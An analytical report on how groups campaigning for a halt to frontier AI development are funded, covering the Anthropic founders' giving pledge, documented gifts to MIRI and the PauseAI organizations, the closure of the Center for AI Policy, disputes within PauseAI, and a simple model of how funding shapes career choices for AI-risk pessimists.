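Anthropic's insiders could now give away far more than Moskovitz or Tallinn has invested in the company. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their wealth, which Dario Amodei presented as a response to inequality, according to Fore (2026) in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*. Before the stock market listing, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued their shares at about $99 billion. At the listing price, the pledge was worth $112 billion, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Its value had grown by about 40% in a month because the share price had risen.

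This money could shrink as fast as it grew. Anthropic's filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, and offers to match employees' donations at up to three to one. Canelakes (2026) stresses in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that all of this depends on the share price.

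Many of the employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The causes mentioned so far are mainly global health, extreme poverty and animal welfare. Coefficient Giving expects to advise some of the donors. In KSL's longer version of Pollard's story, the historian Benjamin Soskis expected AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier tycoons, but said that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe".

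No gift from an Anthropic founder or employee to a halt group had become public by late November 2026, though some may exist because small donations often stay private. Anthropic money may have reached halt groups indirectly through Tallinn's grants, but he has not said whether Anthropic shares paid for any of his giving. He has said that cryptocurrency prices and the difficulty of selling assets limit how much he gives. Anthropic's own political money has gone to other causes, including $20 million that Futurism reported it gave in February 2026 to a super PAC, a committee that can spend without limit on elections, to support candidates who favour stronger AI rules. That gift was more than 13 times PauseAI Global's award from SFF.

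The founders have far more reason than Moskovitz to fear a successful halt campaign. Their combined holding was worth about $140 billion at the listing price, so a $1 million grant that raised the chance of a halt by one in 140,000 would cost them another $1 million in expected share value. Their pledge does not remove the conflict, since a halt would reduce both their private wealth and the money for malaria and animal welfare. An employee who thinks alignment will fail has less to lose by funding such a campaign. If the matching scheme covers any ordinary charity, an employee's $10,000 donation to MIRI or PauseAI US could bring in up to $30,000 more from the company.

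## How much halt groups have received, and from whom

Documented gifts to halt groups between December 2025 and November 2026 total about $18 million. About $16.3 million went to MIRI, based on figures in its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), and three PauseAI organizations shared the rest. Before then, the PauseAI groups had operated on small sums, and MIRI had mostly been spending money donated before it began campaigning for a halt.

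### The documented gifts

The table lists only amounts that the donor or the recipient has published. SFF's figures are awards it has announced, and donors may not have paid all of them yet.

| Group | When | Donor | Amount | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI Global | 2023 to mid-2026 | All donors together | Under $600,000 (total spending) | PauseAI Global |
| MIRI | 2024 | SFF | $54,000 | SFF |
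| PauseAI US | For 2025 | Public fundraiser | $100,000 | PauseAI US |
| MIRI | December 2025 | About 350 donors | $1,802,437 | MIRI |
| MIRI | December 2025 | Tallinn, through SFF (match) | $1.6 million | MIRI |
| MIRI | January 2026 | One anonymous donor | $2.9 million | MIRI |
| MIRI | Early 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz | $10 million | MIRI |
| PauseAI US | May 2026 | Future of Life Institute | $200,000 | Future of Life Institute |
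| PauseAI Global | 2026 | Tallinn, through SFF | $1,017,000 | SFF |
| PauseAI Global | 2026 | Moskovitz, through SFF | $480,000 | SFF |
| PauseAI Deutschland | 2026 | SFF | $38,000 | SFF |
| ControlAI | | | No figure found | |

PauseAI Global did not say in its appeal who funded its first three years. MIRI spent about as much each month in 2025 as PauseAI Global spent in those three years. The 2026 award through SFF is two and a half times everything PauseAI Global had spent before. Some national chapters also raise their own money. PauseAI France, which PauseAI Global calls the first chapter to support itself, has more than a hundred paying members and its own payroll.

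The Future of Life Institute published its grant to PauseAI US on 12 May 2026. If the group's costs have stayed near their 2025 level, the grant covers at least two-thirds of a year. Its stated purpose is to raise public awareness and build community engagement around the message "Don't build powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them safe." The description does not mention lobbying. The table leaves out the $90,000 that one commenter reported giving to PauseAI US, because that money may have been part of the group's fundraiser.

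The biggest gap in these figures is ControlAI's income, which neither the group nor any donor is known to have disclosed. ControlAI campaigns in four countries and has won over hundreds of lawmakers, which must take a sizeable paid staff. As a 501(c)(4) in the United States, it does not have to name its donors publicly. The $18 million is therefore a minimum, and ControlAI may well have more money than all the PauseAI groups combined.

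### How MIRI paid for its change of aim

In 2019 MIRI was still a technical research institute, and Open Philanthropy was one of its main supporters. That year MIRI announced a two-year grant of $2,112,500 from Open Philanthropy and $600,000 from a Berkeley charity. Spread evenly over the two years, the Open Philanthropy grant covered between a seventh and a fifth of MIRI's annual costs. MIRI also had a loyal group of small donors, who gave $45,915 in the first 13.5 seconds of Facebook's Giving Tuesday donation match. Its December appeal raised $601,120 from more than 259 donors, against a goal of $1 million.

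MIRI began to scale back its research in late 2020 and 2021 because it had concluded that alignment work, both at MIRI and elsewhere, was going far too slowly. In the same period it received the largest gift in its history, from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor. MIRI sold the donated tokens for $15,592,829, according to its *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). The donor limited MIRI's spending from the gift to $2.5 million a year for four years and about $5.6 million in 2025. The same investor had given $1.01 million in 2017. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, also made a large gift in 2021.

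Because of these gifts, MIRI did not have to raise money for its turn to public communication and policy in 2023. It planned an appeal for the end of 2024 but dropped it because it had about $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years, partly because its investments had done well. MIRI wrote in an update at the time that it did not know how many supporters of its alignment research would also fund communications and policy work. It thought the new strategy might be easier to fund, because the argument for it was simpler and less technical, or harder, which would force MIRI to scale back. One reader objected that the update included almost nothing about what MIRI had done that year, and a member of MIRI's communications team agreed that donors could reasonably wait for a proper appeal.

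In 2025 MIRI published its book and its draft treaty and spent about $7.1 million. It expected to end the year with $10 million if it raised nothing more, so its reserves had paid for most of that year's campaign. The biggest instalment of the 2021 gift also became available in 2025. Money that donors had given to a research institute therefore paid for much of the best-funded halt campaign to date. There is no record of whether the 2021 donor approved of MIRI's new aim.

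### The December 2025 appeal

MIRI set its $6 million target to bring its reserves up to two years' costs. Its median budget for 2026 was $8 million, made up of roughly $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research, which is now mostly on governance. It therefore needed $16 million in reserve, $6 million more than it had. It hoped to raise $4.4 million from donors and the rest from SFF's match, and it set a further target of $10 million for faster growth.

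Donors had given only $514,853 to MIRI's appeal by Christmas Eve, then gave more than twice as much in the last week of the year, including $582,427 on 31 December. The final total of $1,802,437 includes cheques, employer matches and other gifts that MIRI confirmed in early 2026. With the match, the appeal reached 57% of its target, compared with 60% of a target one-sixth the size in 2019.

Of the approximately 350 donors, 155 had given before. They supplied 62% of the money, averaging about $7,200 each, while the 195 new donors averaged about $3,500. These figures are rough because MIRI counts all its anonymous donors as one person. Compared with 2019, the appeal raised three times as much from about a third more people.

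This partly answers the question MIRI asked in 2024. Old supporters who accepted the new strategy gave about $1.1 million. But at least 259 people gave in the 2019 appeal alone, so on these counts at least 100 of them did not give this time. They may have disagreed with the change or drifted away over the six years. MIRI also noted that cryptocurrency prices had fallen in late 2025, and that donors with cryptocurrency had given it much more in boom years.

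MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 raising the rest of the money, but in January a donor got in touch and offered $2.9 million to complete the appeal. Moskovitz's $10 million came shortly afterwards. MIRI says the new money roughly tripled its reserves. Together with the $10 million MIRI expected to have at the end of 2025, the $16.3 million would cover a little over three years at its 2026 budget.

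### What is known about Moskovitz's gift

The $10 million is the largest documented gift to any halt group since MIRI changed its aim. In its announcement, MIRI thanked Moskovitz but gave no reason for the gift and did not mention Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz does not appear to have explained the gift publicly, and Coefficient Giving does not appear to have said whether it recommended it.

The source of the money is also unclear. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, the couple have money in Moskovitz's personal fortune, in Good Ventures and in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money should go. He could have paid MIRI from any of these. MIRI named him and not Good Ventures, but a charity might do that whichever account paid. The gift therefore shows neither that Coefficient Giving has changed its policy on halt groups nor that Moskovitz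 bypassed his adviser.

It is unclear from his public remarks what he thinks of MIRI's central demand. In October 2025, a few months before the gift, he distanced himself from effective altruists who wanted a pause. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a statement he gave The New York Times for an article on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic went public: "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." He said that he and Tuna had invested in the company to promote safety. He was blunter than he had been a year earlier, but he addressed the statement to the companies, did not ask governments to stop them, and did not mention MIRI.

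A donor can also support MIRI without wanting a halt now. Moskovitz may have wanted mainly to fund its governance team's work on an off-switch or to help the book's authors keep warning the public, or he may have come to agree with MIRI entirely. MIRI has not reported any restriction on how it can use the money.

The sum was about a sixtieth of what Moskovitz and Tuna gave away in the 2025 fiscal year, which Forbes India put at more than $600 million.

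### Halt groups' share of AI safety money

Nobody publishes a reliable total for spending on AI safety. In 2025, a former employee of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that had wanted a licensing law, made the most detailed estimate of the share that goes to advocacy, putting it at less than 3%.

The estimate started with the grants that the main funders list publicly. The former employee looked through them without fully adding them up and concluded that less than 2% of the money went to direct advocacy, meaning lobbying by groups such as 501(c)(4)s. The true share had to be higher, because the lists leave out some political grants and all individual donors. Allowing for this, the former employee was 90% confident that the share was between 1% and 15%. Someone familiar with the field's funding suggested 1% to 10%, with a best guess of 2.5%. The former employee guessed that the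 whole field spends about $800 million a year, so a 2.5% share would be around $20 million.

These numbers are weak. The guess for the whole field ranged from $400 million to $2 billion. Combined with the range for advocacy's share, that means advocacy could have received anywhere from $4 million to $300 million a year. The best guess for that share, 2.5%, came from an unnamed person. The former employee also had an obvious interest in the result, since the center had closed for lack of money, but was open about most of these problems and described the figure as very rough.

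Estimates of funding for halt groups depend more on what they count than on how they add it up. An estimate of direct lobbying would miss most of what MIRI and PauseAI US do, since both are 501(c)(3) charities that mainly try to inform and organize the public. It would probably have excluded Moskovitz's $10 million for MIRI. Much of the money it would include goes to groups that want export controls, safety rules or protection for whistleblowers rather than a halt.

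The same review of funders' lists is more useful for showing who funds lobbying at all. As of 2025, Open Philanthropy had publicly recommended one large contribution to a lobbying group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is based in Washington and has a broad AI agenda. SFF had funded several lobbying groups. The Future of Life Institute had its own lobbying arm and had recently made an exception to fund Encode. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, excluded 501(c)(4)s. The Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, two pooled funds, listed no lobbying grants. Neither did Longview, another adviser to wealthy donors, though it publishes few of its grants. So a lobbying group that SFF turned down in 2025 had few other institutions to ask for money.

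The center's former executive director made the other common estimate, that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate, measured in full-time-equivalent staff. The former employee thought five to one was more realistic. Counting people avoids the problem of unpublished grants but still requires deciding who is an advocate. For example, the members of MIRI's team who drafted an international agreement and then briefed officials about it could be counted as either.

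The two estimates can both be right. If there are *R* researchers for every advocate, advocates make up 1/(1 + *R*) of governance staff. If everyone in the field costs about the same, advocacy's share of all AI safety money is

governance's share × 1/(1 + *R*).

If other governance staff outnumber advocates three to one, advocates are a quarter of governance staff, and advocacy would receive 2.5% of the field's money if governance received 10%. At five to one, governance would have to receive 15% for advocacy to receive the same 2.5%. Either governance share is plausible, since technical research receives most of the field's money, but neither estimate of the ratio came with a figure for governance's share.

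The $18 million documented since December 2025 would be a little over 2% of an $800 million field. That makes halt groups look better funded than they usually are, because MIRI plans to spread its two largest gifts over several years. The share falls to about 0.6% without those two gifts, and to about 0.2% without any of MIRI's funding. Including ControlAI's missing income would raise all three percentages.

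According to Manifund, a platform that gives individuals budgets to award as small grants, Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, to an organization formed by the merger of Timaeus and Resolution. That is nearly nine times the total in the table for the year to November 2026. Timaeus, an alignment research group, started with $143,000 from four people using Manifund budgets in August 2023, the year PauseAI began. PauseAI Global spent less than $600,000 in the three years that followed. Manifund cites Timaeus as one of its best successes, so most research groups will have grown far less. But a research group that does well with its first small grants can then ask Coefficient Giving for a large one, and protest groups have had no comparable next step.

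### Dependence on a few donors

Three donors gave nearly 90% of the $18 million. Moskovitz gave $10.48 million (58%), MIRI's anonymous donor gave 16%, and Tallinn gave about 15%. Coefficient Giving is not in the table because there are no published grants from it to these groups for halt work.

Moskovitz supplied 61% of MIRI's new money, but MIRI already has the $10 million, and its reserves and several hundred regular donors would give it time to adjust if he gave nothing more. MIRI has also depended on one person before, when the 2021 cryptocurrency gift, at $2.5 million a year, covered between a third and a half of its annual costs.

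PauseAI Global has much less protection against losing a donor. Almost all its known money for the coming year comes from one SFF round, about two-thirds of it from Tallinn and the rest from Moskovitz. PauseAI US has a different main institutional donor, the Future of Life Institute. Tallinn co-founded the institute, so it is only partly independent of the other two donors, although it has its own money, including a very large gift from Buterin.

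The same two men support both MIRI and PauseAI Global, so both groups could lose money at the same time if either man changed his mind or his fortune shrank. The field's main critics of frontier AI companies also depend heavily on two early investors in Anthropic.

### Why MIRI attracts more than PauseAI

MIRI's age explains much of its funding. It has been collecting supporters since 2000 and was well known when the cryptocurrency booms of 2017 and 2021 made some of them rich. Its largest donor had given once before, Tallinn had known Yudkowsky since 2009, and returning donors gave most of the money in its latest public appeal. PauseAI began in 2023 and had no such supporters.

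A group's size also affects how much it can receive. MIRI had an $8 million budget for 2026, so it could use $10 million without becoming a different kind of organization. PauseAI Global's most ambitious plan costs about $3.5 million a year. A donor with a great deal of money and little time can give as much through one decision about MIRI as through dozens of decisions about protest groups.

MIRI also has more to show donors. Its book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, with endorsements from former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and a retired three-star general. MIRI reports that several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking. PauseAI Global has held a march in London and a conference at the European Parliament, but it could not count how many people took part in its campaigns until it introduced its email tool in 2026. Neither group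 can yet show that it has changed a law, and MIRI says it is too early to judge the book's effect with confidence.

A donor to MIRI also knows roughly which views they will have to defend, because MIRI speaks through a small staff whose opinions are on record. Funding a protest group probably brings more surprises, since anyone can turn up with a placard. This difference may have mattered to Moskovitz, who has complained about having to defend grants, but that is only an inference because he has not explained either of his gifts to halt groups.

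MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting its book than the book earned, and expected no net income from sales. The appeal came three months after publication, when interviews with the authors had already had millions of views, yet the 195 new donors gave only about $685,000, or 4% of the $16.3 million. MIRI has received more than PauseAI mainly because of a handful of rich donors, at least two of whom had supported it long before it wanted a halt.

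PauseAI Global might close some of the gap by improving its fundraising. Its plan for a budget of about $1 million a year includes a fundraising director, and the 2026 award through SFF is large enough to pay for one.

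## What scarce funding does to advocacy organizations

When PauseAI Global published its appeal in mid-2026, it had about four months of money left. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that wanted a licensing law, had already run out of money in 2025 and closed.

### The Center for AI Policy

The center was a 501(c)(4) that lobbied Congress directly. In two years its staff held 406 meetings with congressional staff and ran eight briefings that reached more than 150 of them. They wrote a model licensing law that relied on independent auditors and also covered hardware security, liability and emergency powers. For lawmakers who would not go that far, they drafted narrower bills on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and planning by frontier developers.

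A former employee, who also estimated advocacy's share of AI safety money, later wrote an account of the closure. He admitted that nobody really knew whether the work had made a difference. Three congressional offices had accepted the center's edits to their draft bills, one of which expanded the powers of a safety office. The center endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. He did not name a law that passed as a result, and he described the center as built for future impact.

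Besides the loss of funding, the former employee considered three explanations for the closure. The first was that the center had made mistakes. It hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about how to pursue its mission, and two founding team members left early. He also thought funders held advocacy to too high a standard because they feared it would polarize the issue or use up policymakers' attention. Finally, he saw a bias towards research in how funders work. By his count, the major funders employed four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts.

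He began writing believing that funders were broadly opposed to advocacy. While he was drafting, several people who knew the funding world told him that the center's trouble came mainly from its own shortcomings. He then gave those shortcomings more weight, and concluded that few funders rejected advocacy altogether but many set a standard that hardly any group could meet. He knew of no funder that had dismissed the center without at least a brief look. Nobody he consulted thought the center had done more harm than good.

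He did not name these people, and anyone close to a funder has some reason to blame the applicant. But SFF's record supports their account. It funded the center several times, including $288,000 in 2024, so it had no rule against funding this kind of work. In the same round, it recommended more than five times as much for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another lobbying group. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of management, because the Action Fund also sought less demanding policies, and by 2025 it was concentrating on the security of AI chips.

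The center's mistakes were probably connected to the other two problems. The former employee counted more than ten fellowships that train people for AI safety research and none that train advocates, and a new group recruiting from such a small pool is likely to make some bad hires. Having few possible funders also makes mistakes more dangerous. Of the seven funders whose grants he reviewed, only three had publicly supported a lobbying group. If each funder independently rejected groups with the center's faults half the time, all three would reject a lobbying group one time in eight, while all seven would reject a research group with the same faults one time in 128. In practice the gap is smaller, because funders talk to each other.

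The center never asked for a halt, so its closure is evidence about ambitious advocacy in general. The former employee thought the closure left donors who expected very powerful AI within five years with little to fund between PauseAI and modest measures that were unlikely to be enough. He compiled the center's internal documents for anyone who wanted to found a successor. Halt groups have since raised about $18 million, most of it for MIRI, which suggests that the center did not fail simply because its demand was too radical for donors.

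### PauseAI Global's runway

PauseAI Global described what it could do with three yearly budgets. The last column below shows how long SFF's later award of about $1.5 million would last at each level with no other funding.

| Yearly budget | What it would buy | How long the SFF award would last |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | The executive team and two conferences a year, no bigger than before | 5 years |
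| About $1 million | Directors for operations, policy and fundraising; two new regional organizers; bigger conferences; money for chapters, including new ones in Asia | 18 months |
| About $3.5 million | Five regional organizers; senior public affairs staff in places like Britain and the EU; a content team; a chief of staff; paid campaigns; about ten times as much for chapters | 5 months |

PauseAI Global called the lowest funding level "survival", but it was about 50% more than the group's average annual spending since 2023. A loose group of around twenty people shaped the organization's direction until December 2025, when a small paid team took over. The change probably made it easier for a large donor to trust the organization, but salaries are due every month whether or not a grant has arrived.

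One reader of the appeal asked whether local organizers knew that the central staff might be gone within months. Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, replied that he was being open with them but did not want to alarm them more than necessary. He had just heard of a donation that would add about two months of funding. If the money ran out, PauseAI would lose its paid staff and go back to being run by volunteers, but unlike the Center for AI Policy, it did not expect to disappear.

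Some of PauseAI's chapters faced the shortage earlier. *One year of PauseAI UK* mentioned, far down in the post, that PauseAI Global could fund the British chapter only until the end of June 2026 and that the chapter had no money after that. A reader worked out that it might have a month to raise £25,000. In its appeal, PauseAI UK said it could last about three months at minimal spending and wanted donations for salaries and other basic costs.

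PauseAI Global does not appear to have published any account of its finances since October. The SFF award is five times its survival budget, so it should have prevented the collapse, although donors may not have paid all of it yet.

Even so, the money may have come too late for one of PauseAI Global's main purposes, which is to have organizers in place before a sudden crisis makes politicians willing to act. In September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Fournes thought that moment had come. He urged people in AI safety to drop everything for a few days and contact journalists and politicians, preferably through existing groups, which he said lacked capacity. Any regional organizers hired with the SFF money will have started after those few days.

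### The quarrel over PauseAI US

PauseAI Global's appeal mentioned PauseAI US only to say that it was a separate organization with different leaders. The reader who thought nobody could judge PauseAI Global without considering PauseAI US called the appeal's history incomplete because it left out how the two had developed together. Staff answered that the post was already very long and that they wanted to be accurate about another organization. The reader said this sounded like customer service. Staff asked for a few days, and later said they would defer to Fournes, who was on leave.

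Much of the reader's complaint was about Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US. In the LessWrong discussion of the appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, the reader alleged that Elmore had repeatedly attacked people in AI safety on social media. By the reader's account, she had compared the reader to a supporter of slavery for going to a conference that Anthropic employees also attended. The reader had asked PauseAI US and PauseAI Global to oppose this behavior and said both had refused. The reader would not give money to PauseAI US while Elmore was there, or to PauseAI Global while it shared the name and told its history this way.

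An employee of PauseAI US replied that the group's top priority was getting volunteers to meet congressional staff in their home districts. The employee agreed with Elmore that it is wrong to join an AI company if you think it has a serious chance of destroying humanity, but did not respond to the specific allegations. Another reader called this a deflection.

The same posts can also attract donors. A third reader spent some time on Elmore's account, liked much of it and thought the movement was probably better off with her. This reader was considering a donation, partly because PauseAI US was unlikely to receive much Anthropic money. The Future of Life Institute had given PauseAI US $200,000 that May.

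Around the start of September 2026, PauseAI publicly withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership, saying that attacking people's character was incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence. Violence was already a sensitive subject for these groups. In April, *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) had described them as facing questions after an attack on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

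Many people in the discussion of *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* thought the break was necessary but the stated reason was poor. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote that if he ran PauseAI Global, he would be frantic to cut ties and would probably change the organization's name, though he did not endorse every reason it gave. Others thought a movement that accuses companies of endangering everyone must be able to judge people's character. One commenter thought PauseAI US might now shut down for lack of money.

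The break also hurt PauseAI Global. One reader of the appeal thought its strategy was close to the best available but had not donated, mainly because frontier AI is built in the United States and, to a lesser extent, China, and PauseAI Global works in neither. A donor who avoids PauseAI US therefore has no other PauseAI to fund in America. The shared name also wasted volunteers' time. In *Best way to start a local group*, someone who had volunteered for PauseAI before describes applying to start a chapter and realizing only later that the application had gone to PauseAI US. More than a month later, there was still no reply.

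### Unpaid work and time spent raising money

Fournes worked in deep learning for about ten years before he joined PauseAI, then worked full-time for two years without pay, mostly building PauseAI France. At least one other member left a software job in 2026 to volunteer full-time. Only people with savings or other support can do this for long, so who leads an unfunded movement depends partly on who can afford to work without pay. PauseAI Global says that local groups sometimes ended because one or two volunteers became busy or moved away.

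A volunteer in Australia spent about six hours writing a first email to a politician, then did badly in the first meeting, with a staffer who claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI. The volunteer's chapter now shares sample emails and sends experienced volunteers along to first meetings, and it credits PauseAI Global for advice and materials. A small amount of central spending can keep many volunteers from repeating the same mistakes.

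A shortage of staff can also damage a group's reputation. Elmore was still handling media work almost alone when she wrote a press release for an early protest at OpenAI. It wrongly said the company had changed its charter, the document that sets out its guiding principles. OpenAI had changed its usage policy, a much less serious matter. Volunteers proofread the release but missed the error. One protester accused Elmore of misleading people. She replied that it was an honest mistake and that she had spent hours tracking down and correcting every copy. After the incident, she decided that her first employee would check everything.

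Fundraising also takes time. In a comment under *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore described taking part in a donation election, in which members of an online forum vote on how to divide a pot of money. She spent a lot of time answering demanding questions and ranked well, but received nothing from the pot. Some people who had read the discussion donated separately. She thought the effort had paid for itself but was perhaps not the best use of her time, and she decided to stop trying to persuade that audience. PauseAI Global could hire a fundraiser only at the $1 million level, so in a group on the survival budget, executives have to spend some of their own time fundraising.

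### Results that donors can count

The former employee of the Center for AI Policy thought that funders favour groups with quick, concrete results, which lobbying seldom produces. He gave no example of a grant refused for this reason. But groups that need money soon have reason to present whatever they can count, such as the center's 406 meetings, which measure effort. PauseAI Global's appeal similarly lists a march of 300 people, thousands of emails and chapters in more than 15 countries.

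Someone who attended that march, in London in February 2026, disputed the appeal's claim that people who came because of present-day harms ended up supporting a pause of their own accord. The attendee said this did not happen at the closing assembly. People sat at tables of about eight and listed their worries, and extinction appeared on some lists because some of them already believed in it. The organizers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march began. The attendee, who was considering a donation, assumed that somebody had misunderstood the order of events. The error may well have been innocent, but the claim had given donors evidence that a march could change minds.

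A group's legal form also affects how much it can raise. Donor-advised funds, foundations and company matching schemes often cannot give to a 501(c)(4) like the Center for AI Policy. The former employee estimated that this put about 38% of American giving out of reach. He saw an opportunity for small donors, whose gifts could decide whether a lobbying group survived.

PauseAI US chose the other legal form, which caps its lobbying. The reader who liked Elmore's posts had most of their donation money in a donor-advised fund. Because of the tax rules, the reader thought of PauseAI US first, before knowing much about how the two groups differed.

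### Pressure to soften the message

In 2023, Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author who gave only the name Gabe accused much of the AI safety field of hiding its beliefs. They wrote that many people had told them privately that stopping progress towards human-level AI would be good but was not feasible. These people therefore argued in public for something milder, so that politicians would take them seriously. Leahy and Gabe called this lying because it predictably led others to false beliefs.

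They said it had done practical harm. Listeners had often told them that they were a minority and that most of the field disagreed with a stop, and they took "the field" to mean people close to Open Philanthropy. AI companies then used this against them. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which had helped to develop the idea, presented it as a middle way between a moratorium and doing nothing, which made a moratorium look extreme. They wanted ARC and Open Philanthropy to announce together that a sane world would stop, and that there was a more than 10% chance that everyone would die otherwise.

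Several readers rejected the charge of lying. One pointed out that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15. Another asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy or in the companies' safety teams believed the proposed statement. If they did not, the accusation would misrepresent ordinary disagreement as dishonesty. Leahy and Gabe relied on private conversations and did not say who had told them what, so outsiders cannot check how many people were holding back their views.

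They did name Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, and called his silence the loudest. A reader replied that Christiano had published his view that day. Christiano wrote that if the world were united around reducing catastrophic risk, a long, enforced global pause that also covered some hardware would cut the risk significantly. He thought governments were unlikely to agree to one without much clearer evidence of danger, and that a pause on large training runs in the West alone might do harm. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy publicly took a similar position that year.

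These statements show that two of the most prominent people in question openly believed a united world should pause AI development, though both put their effort into policies that let it continue under conditions. Leahy and Gabe were therefore partly right about what the two believed. A politician who heard only about those policies would have underestimated how much sympathy there was for a halt.

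None of this shows that grants made anyone speak more softly. Leahy and Gabe blamed the softer language on the desire for influence and for good relations with AI companies. They mentioned funders as people whose example others copy, which could lead people to soften their language even without grants.

One commenter in the 2026 discussion of the break with PauseAI US claimed more directly that SFF had blocked all funding for PauseAI. The commenter said this was because SFF had stopped funding advocacy and anything resembling a call for violence, which it defined broadly enough to include jokes by fictional characters. The commenter thought this had made PauseAI Global afraid of upsetting large funders, and that this fear explained its odd rule against criticizing anyone's character. SFF does not appear to have confirmed any of this, and its 2026 list includes awards to PauseAI Global, PauseAI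 Deutschland and other advocacy groups. SFF may have refused funding earlier, but the commenter gave no dates.

PauseAI Global's appeal looks written for donors who doubt that a pause will happen. In it, the group says little about the merits of a pause and calls it a tool that they would give up for a better one. Fournes still defended the demand when readers pressed him, saying that a movement needs one simple request and that a precise request makes the movement harder for politicians or companies to take over.

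PauseAI groups also sometimes leave out the risk of extinction when they talk to the public. The attendee at the London march complained that the PauseAI speaker never mentioned it, and said the group's campaigns to contact British members of parliament had left it out too. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join the chapter care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI, but said the chapter keeps extinction at the centre of its message to politicians. Here the pressure to leave extinction out seems to come from the need for allies and members, and a richer group would feel it too.

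Reputation may matter as much as money. One reader, whose organization had surveyed French opinion and found support for slowing AI development, wondered why people who agreed with PauseAI did not want to be associated with it. Fournes blamed a lack of resources. He said the Future of Life Institute had spent $17 million in 2024 and that ControlAI's budget was about ten times PauseAI's. But he also said that people like Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, deliberately keep some distance from PauseAI to protect their position in the middle, which more money for PauseAI would not change.

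MIRI's experience is mixed evidence on whether dependence on donors restrains advocacy. It began demanding a worldwide shutdown while it was living on reserves, so no donor could have stopped it by withholding a grant. But after it had campaigned for the shutdown for two years, Moskovitz still gave it $10 million.

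## How funding changes which bets a pessimist can make

A pessimist who wants to work on AI risk has to judge which kind of work would help most and which kind somebody will pay for, and the two often differ. PauseAI's chief executive worked full-time for two years without pay, while safety staff at the largest AI companies can earn millions of dollars a year.

### A simple model

Let *v* be the value of a piece of work if a person can keep doing it for as long as it takes, and let *s* be the probability that they can. If work that stops early achieves nothing, each bet is worth

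*s* × *v*,

and someone who wants to do the most good should choose the bet with the highest product.

Suppose Dana is choosing between a safety job at an AI company and organizing for a halt. She values the company job at 1.5, in arbitrary units, and is 90% sure she could keep it, so its expected value is 1.35. She thinks halt work is equally likely to be good, with a value of 3, or poor, with a value of 0.5, which averages 1.75. If she has a 30% chance of finding steady pay for halt work, its expected value is 0.53, and the company job is the better bet. If donors raise that chance to 80%, the expected value of halt work rises to 1.40, and organizing is the better bet. Her opinion of a halt is the same in both cases, but her best choice changes once her chance of steady pay passes about 77%.

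Funding would matter less to someone gloomier than Dana. A person who valued the company job at only 0.5 would get 0.45 from it, and would choose halt work even at a 30% chance of steady pay. Someone with savings can also fund their own work for a few years. Funding therefore most influences people who think a halt is somewhat better than the alternatives and who need a salary.

The model undervalues work that stops early. PauseAI expected volunteers to carry on if its paid staff had to leave. If interrupted work keeps a fraction *f* of its value, each bet is worth *v* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *f*). With a 30% chance of steady pay, *f* would have to be just over three-quarters for campaigning for a halt to match the company job. A campaign that lost all its organizers would probably keep less than that.

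### What a refusal tells an applicant

Now suppose Dana applies for a grant and the funder says no. She thinks the funder would refuse good halt work 60% of the time and poor halt work 90% of the time. Given the refusal, the chance that her work is good falls from 50% to 40%, and its average value falls from 1.75 to 1.5. Even if another source of pay keeps *s* at 80%, halt work is now worth 1.20, and the company job is again the better bet.

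| Dana's option | *v* | *s* | *s* × *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company job | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.35 |
| Halt work, unreliable pay | 1.75 | 0.3 | 0.53 |
| Halt work, reliable pay | 1.75 | 0.8 | 1.40 |
| Halt work, reliable pay, after one refusal | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.20 |

A refusal can therefore hurt her plan by withholding money and by lowering her opinion of the work. In this example, losing the money does far more damage.

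An acceptance would be more informative. It would raise the chance that her work is good to 80% and its average value to 2.5, which gives 2.0 at *s* = 0.8. So Dana should apply before she decides. If she takes up halt work after an acceptance and the company job after a refusal, she can expect about 1.51, more than from either choice made without applying. Coefficient Giving's old application form took an hour at most.

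The more applicants a funder turns down, the less a pessimist should learn from being refused. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the blog's grants programme received 654 applications and funded 42. Suppose half the applicants deserved money and the programme picked all 42 from that half. Then 285 of the 612 it refused were also deserving, so a refused applicant's chance of being good would fall only from 50% to 47%. Scott Alexander, who runs the programme, turned down some ideas he thought were great, for reasons that included being unable to investigate them deeply enough, having a conflict of interest and running out of money.

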